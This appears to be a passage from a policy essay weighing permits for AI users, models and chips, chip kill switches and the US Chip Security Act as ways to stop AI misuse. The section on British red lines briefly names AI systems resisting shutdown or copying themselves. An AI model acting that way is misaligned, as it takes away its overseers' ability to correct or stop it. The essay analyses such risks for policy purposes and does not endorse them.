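The first step is almost true by definition, but someone other than the misuser can usually end the misuse. Cloud companies switch off rented machines, and cryptocurrency exchanges freeze stolen money. After the Binance theft, American agencies helped to freeze, seize or return nearly half of the stolen funds, without the thieves' cooperation.

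The second step is also true, though nobody knows how many people it applies to. One modern server can run the strongest open-weight model. The few public cases mostly involve modest damage, but nobody monitors private copies, so these cases are weak evidence that the problem is small.

The third step omits measures that work without finding the attacker, such as fixing vulnerable software. These reduce the damage but leave the attacker's system running.

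These three steps are not enough to support the conclusion. A legal duty to get a permit is itself an order, and a gang that ignores an order to stop will ignore this one too. Requiring a permit in advance therefore helps only if the equipment does not work without one. Even then, supporters have to assume that misusers cannot get unlocked equipment and that the issuer can tell misusers from honest applicants. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the value of a permit regime depends mainly on how far they hold.

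### Permits for users, models and chips

A government could require permits for people, models or chips, and a misuser would evade each requirement differently.

| Permit for | Example | What enforces it | How a misuser avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Vetted access to a provider's strongest models | The provider's account system | Steals an approved account or runs a private copy |
| Models | Official approval before release | The law, applied to whoever offers the model | Downloads an unapproved model |
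| Chips | A licence that expires | The chip | Uses an unlocked chip or gets a licence under a false name |

Providers already run permit schemes for users, and Congress may add an official one. The annual US defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A user permit lets the issuer ask what the person wants the system for, which is the most relevant question. The issuer of a chip permit learns much less about purpose, but a chip permit is the only one of the three that could stop someone from running a private copy.

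### The British red lines

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, has proposed a permit for models. Her clause is among the amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have to assess and approve certain AI products before a company could offer them in Britain. The company would have to show that its product could not cross any of seven "red lines".

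Some of the red lines concern runaway behavior, such as a system resisting shutdown or copying itself, and others concern misuse. A product must not be able to help hostile states or non-state groups develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure. It also must not support terrorist attacks on essential services, substantially speed up sophisticated attacks on them, or deceive populations at scale.

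AISI would find this standard very hard to apply, because testers can show that a model is able to do something but not that no user will ever get it to do so. AISI has found in tests that leading models can attack simulated company networks, so a literal reading of the standard would keep most of the best models out of Britain, including those that British security teams use to find flaws. AISI would probably have to ask instead whether a product's safeguards were good enough in practice.

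Such a judgement can be challenged quickly. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet the US Commerce Department restricted the model three days after its release. Kidron's clause sets no expiry date for an approval and no procedure for withdrawing one, so an approval would work more like a single inspection than a licence that needs renewal.

The clause's scope is also uncertain. It applies only to AI products that count as "relevant digital services" under existing British regulations, and Kidron tabled another amendment to find out whether that term includes chatbots and large language models. A criminal who runs a downloaded model at home offers no service to anyone. AISI might also need new legal powers to act as a regulator. UK Parliament lists a reference to a separate clause from Lord Clement-Jones on the institute's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

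The minister replied that regulating developers would not stop hostile actors. This is correct about a foreign intelligence service with its own copy of a model, which would not submit anything to AISI. The reply is weaker for hostile actors who use commercial services, as the Chinese group did when it ran its 2025 espionage campaign through Claude, because better safeguards on an approved product would hinder them.

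Approval could matter most for open-weight models, because no one can withhold the weights after release. A British law could make a British developer wait for approval, but Moonshot could publish its weights in China whatever AISI decided, and British criminals could download them. The minister's reply therefore helps the case for chip permits, since hostile actors who ignore a British regulator still need hardware to run the model.

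### What the issuer would have to decide

Technical proposals for chip licences usually refer to an "authoriser" without specifying its rules. Those rules would determine whether the system stopped criminals or mainly inconvenienced lawful users.

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro writes that either the chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government, would sign licences under RAND's scheme. The chipmaker knows its direct customers and can act quickly, but it earns money from every chip it sells and has little reason to scrutinise a good customer. A government department has no such commercial interest, but it does have political interests. An international body would reassure foreign buyers more than either of these, but its members might disagree about whom to refuse.

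The conditions for getting a licence are equally important. Checking the applicant's name would achieve little. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while American officials can take years to uncover what it does and blacklist it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

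An expiring licence alone would not have stopped him. The Malaysian company could have kept applying for renewals and passing them to the machines in China. The issuer would have refused only if it had known that the chips had moved, so a licence aimed at smuggling also needs a reliable check on location. Inspectors cannot always provide that check. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines.

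If a permit lapses whenever the issuer fails to act on a renewal, a backlog or budget dispute could switch off an honest company's chips. The law could instead require the issuer to sign every renewal unless it had recorded a reason to refuse. The chips would still be off by default, but their owner would have a right to keep them on. This rule would suit hospitals and ordinary businesses, but the issuer might reasonably demand new evidence at each renewal from an unknown buyer in a country where chips often disappear.

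Appeals need to be decided before the licence expires. Anthropic waited 18 days for the US government to lift the June restrictions completely. A company with one-day licences would have lost the use of its chips for at least 17 of those days. A fairer procedure would keep the chips running on short licences until an independent judge had heard the case, except in emergencies. That exception would need a strict time limit, or officials would be tempted to call every case an emergency.

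Foreign buyers will also want protection from the issuer's own government. One way to provide it is to use the designs that divide the signing power among several key-holders. Suppose the United States, the buyer's government and a third country each held a key, and a chip needed any two signatures. The United States could not switch off the chip alone, because the other two could renew its licence. But they could also keep it running after the United States had discovered real misuse. Stronger protection for foreign buyers against American abuse therefore makes the lock less reliable for enforcing US export rules.

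### Chips already sold

When a permit regime began, a large stock of existing chips would have no lock. A software update might add a licensing system to some of them, but an owner who planned to misuse the chips would not install it. The strongest designs need special circuits that manufacturers can put only in new chips.

Supporters can answer that old chips will soon matter less. Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and every chip sold after a certain date has a lock. After one year, the unlocked chips account for 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of the total. Their share falls to 1 ÷ 2.5<sup>2</sup>, or 16%, after two years and to about 6% after three. The last column below assumes that a tenth of the new computing power also falls outside the regime, for example because some manufacturers refuse to take part.

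| Years after the start | Total computing power | Unlocked share if every new chip has a lock | Unlocked share if a tenth of new computing power escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 16% |

The falling share of computing power that is unlocked is a misleading measure of protection against misuse. Even if every new chip is locked, the amount of unlocked computing power stays the same until the old chips wear out. If a tenth of new computing power is left unlocked, the unlocked amount grows to about two and a half times its starting level within three years.

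The share matters in a race to train the most powerful model, because the winner will probably need a large part of the world's newest chips. For ordinary misuse, the absolute amount matters more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, 24 of them could run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that year's supply could run more than 5,800 copies.

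If chipmakers took the 18 months to four years that CNAS expected, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, the world would by then have about four to 39 times as much unlocked computing power as it has now. This is a good reason to start early, but CNAS also warns against rushing. A badly designed lock could leave honest owners with less secure chips and still fail to stop a capable attacker.

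The regime would also have to cover more hardware over time. CNAS points out that better chips and software steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given dangerous ability. A rule covering only data centre chips might therefore have to extend to the graphics cards in home computers, which can already run smaller models.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a much milder measure that people often confuse with a kill switch for chips. It would make American exporters verify where their AI chips are, but it would not shut the chips down.

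The June 2026 version in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require every exported data centre chip to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be a site inspection, a trusted company's statement that it still controls the chips, or an electronic location check. The electronic check would time the chip's reply to a signal, as in the 5G design by Rajaraman and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

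A smuggled chip would fail the check but keep working. The authorities could then investigate the seller or refuse the seller future exports. The June text lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would help investigators who traced an attack to a machine abroad, and would give a future permit issuer the register it would need.

The bill's June wording is weaker than the ban on kill switches that supporters describe. It says that nothing in the measure should be read as directing the department to require one. An official could argue that this leaves the department free to require one if it chooses. The text also lets the department require stronger mechanisms after later reviews, which must consider ways to prevent unauthorised use. A chipmaker would have a good case in court that Congress did not intend these mechanisms to include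 an off-switch, but an explicit prohibition would settle the matter.

The measure has wide support. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Ted Lieu, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, among its original sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In early December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

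A senior House Republican released the text of that package on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the package takes language from the Chip Security Act. As of 9 December the measure was not law, and its wording may differ from the June version.

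Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). But in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Even if Foster is right, he was talking about tracking chips, which is technically much easier than building a lock that a hostile owner cannot remove.

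### Cost and the risk of losing foreign buyers

The cost of tracking looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It puts the cost of the bill's new duties on private companies at less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the duty of companies without export licences to provide information. It leaves out the security measures that licensed exporters would have to pay for.

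A permit regime would cost more, because officials would have to judge applications and hear appeals, and manufacturers would have to redesign their chips. The extra circuits might be cheap, because they would take up little of the chip. Failed renewals would be a more serious expense, because honest customers would lose work. Nobody has built such a system, so any estimate of that cost would be a guess.

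Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, an American technology policy think tank, argues that customers would pay for a feature they do not want. His article responds to the RAND and CNAS proposals of 2024. He expects the locks to raise computing costs worldwide and make American chips less competitive, while China develops its own supply. He also thinks users in the United States and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their machines without their consent.

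He finds the American position inconsistent. Officials in Washington have objected to Chinese control over apps, drones, cars and port cranes in the United States, and they would be outraged if another country put an off-switch in products Americans use. The defence bill that contains the chip measures strengthens his point, because it would also ban Chinese vehicles from the American market until at least 2042. Regulators had earlier cited the risk of drivers' data reaching China. A foreign government could use similar reasoning to reject an American chip that needs regular permission from Washington.

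The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location verification would help exports. If companies could verify where their chips were, the United States could allow more sales to trusted partners without supplying smugglers who sell to China. CNAS makes a similar case and suggests exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Buyers might then accept a lock in return for easier access to the best chips.

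This bargain is attractive for location checks because the buyer gives up little. With a lock, the buyer also accepts that somebody else can stop its data centre. A company in the Gulf might still agree if it could not get advanced chips otherwise. But it might prefer slightly slower Chinese chips with no American lock, if it could buy them, especially after seeing the June order cut off British users of Claude overnight.

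American chip sellers could lose their strong position before a permit regime takes full effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that China cannot yet meet world demand for AI chips. But American sellers would not have secure locks ready for at least a year or two, and the share of chips without locks would then take several more years to fall. Chinese manufacturers could use that time to win customers. Beijing has already denounced the American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could also sell chips with its own locks, which would leave some buyers dependent on China's permission.

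RAND's milder alternative, called a fixed set, would limit how many chips can communicate at high speed. A buyer could use a small group of chips freely but could not combine thousands of them to train a powerful model. Castro considers this much less controversial, but it would do very little about misuse, because one server is enough to run an existing model.

### Surveillance and new weaknesses

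In 2025 Nvidia answered calls for controls inside its chips with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a device. Critics often cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read users' private messages. Security experts warned that criminals might find the same way in, and the government abandoned the project after fierce opposition.

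The comparison is unfair to a simple chip licence, because the owner would know about the lock and pass the licences to the chip, and the issuer would not need to see the owner's data. CNAS argues that good designs can let an outsider verify a few facts without secret monitoring.

Nvidia's objection to kill switches is harder to answer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the Chip Security Act by arguing that a location check cannot stop a chip from running. Supporters of a default-off licence cannot use that defence, because the licence is designed to stop chips. They have to defend the switch itself, including the risk that an attacker disables the issuer to stop honest owners' chips.

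Privacy would depend more on the issuer's records than on the circuits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they had evidence of a problem. But the June text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record and require companies to supply the information. A list of who owns which chips, and where they are, would be useful to police. It would also interest a government that wanted to watch a newspaper or a political opponent, and a hostile state choosing targets.

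Pressure on the issuer to collect more information would probably grow. An issuer that does not know what a chip is computing cannot distinguish fraud from medical research, so the first serious crime committed on licensed chips would lead to calls for officials to inspect the computations. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the issuer to information about ownership, location and proven misuse, and by requiring new legislation before it could ask for anything else.

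### Abuse by the issuer

The Commerce Department had to write a letter and cite a law to stop Fable in June. The legal basis was doubtful, but a company could challenge it in court and lawyers could examine it in public. But an official who controlled chip licences could stop a company's machines by not answering its application, and the company might not know for some time whether it was being punished or just delayed.

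Governments would be strongly tempted to use a permit system as leverage over companies. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, a government could threaten the company's computing power as well as its federal contracts.

Safeguards could make a permit regime harder to abuse. Parliament or Congress could require the issuer to renew permits unless it published specific grounds for refusal, and could divide the signing keys among bodies that did not answer to the same minister. Courts could award compensation for wrongful refusals. These safeguards would work best in countries where officials already obey the courts. An authoritarian government that ran its own permit system could switch off a dissident group's machines, and it might cite American or British practice as a precedent.

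Supporters can reply that governments already license things people need, including cars and medicines, and that few people consider those systems tyrannical. The analogy is limited because a chip would check for a permit every time, while a car does not check the driver's licence, so a driver whose licence expires by mistake can still drive to hospital in an emergency.

### A large power for a small group of misusers

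A permit regime would require every owner of an AI chip to get permission, although almost all of them use their chips legally. The burden might be tolerable if only data centre chips needed permits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figures for smuggled chips imply a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each, so most owners are companies or public institutions that already deal with regulators, and automatic renewal would require little of them.

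Extending the permit regime to graphics cards would make it fairly comprehensive, but hundreds of millions of people would then need a licence for a home computer. Without that extension, the regime could be fairly unobtrusive, but a criminal could go on using those cards to write phishing emails or simple malware.

Only a severe danger would justify even the narrower version. Preventing a biological attack that could kill millions might be worth requiring every data centre to obtain permission. Fraud and data theft are unlikely to meet that standard, since identity checks for people who rent chips and faster suspension orders would stop more of these crimes than permits would, with much less burden.

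### Whom the regime would stop

The buyer of smuggled chips is the best target. If the chips were new, well protected and subject to a location check, they would stop working soon after leaving their approved site. Smugglers could no longer promise customers working chips, so prices and profits would fall. This would do more than the Chip Security Act, which leaves the buyer with a working chip even after officials discover the theft.

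A permit regime would most affect a state that needs thousands of new chips and cannot make them. North Korea is an example, though its hackers could probably manage with a few older servers. The hackers could also rent machines abroad under false names or hijack someone else's, and an innocent company would then hold the licence.

A state with its own chip industry could avoid the regime. China would not build an American lock into chips for its own army or intelligence services. The United States could slow Chinese chip production by restricting sales of manufacturing equipment, as another measure in the defence bill is meant to do, but that export control requires no permits. A permit regime could include Chinese chips only if China agreed to take part, and China would want a share of the power to sign permits.

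A permit regime would not affect a criminal with one old server, because the machine has no lock and runs without a licence. As data centres replaced their equipment, more such servers would reach the second-hand market. They would eventually become too slow for the newest models, but until they wore out they would still run the models that already help with fraud and hacking.

Misuse by the state that issues the permits would be the hardest to stop, because that state could approve its own chips or order a batch without locks for its armed forces. Only a key-holder outside its control could refuse it permission, and no major military is likely to let a foreign government or an international body turn off its computers. If that state used AI for unlawful surveillance, its chips would keep running, and it could deny licences to the companies and campaigners who tried to resist.
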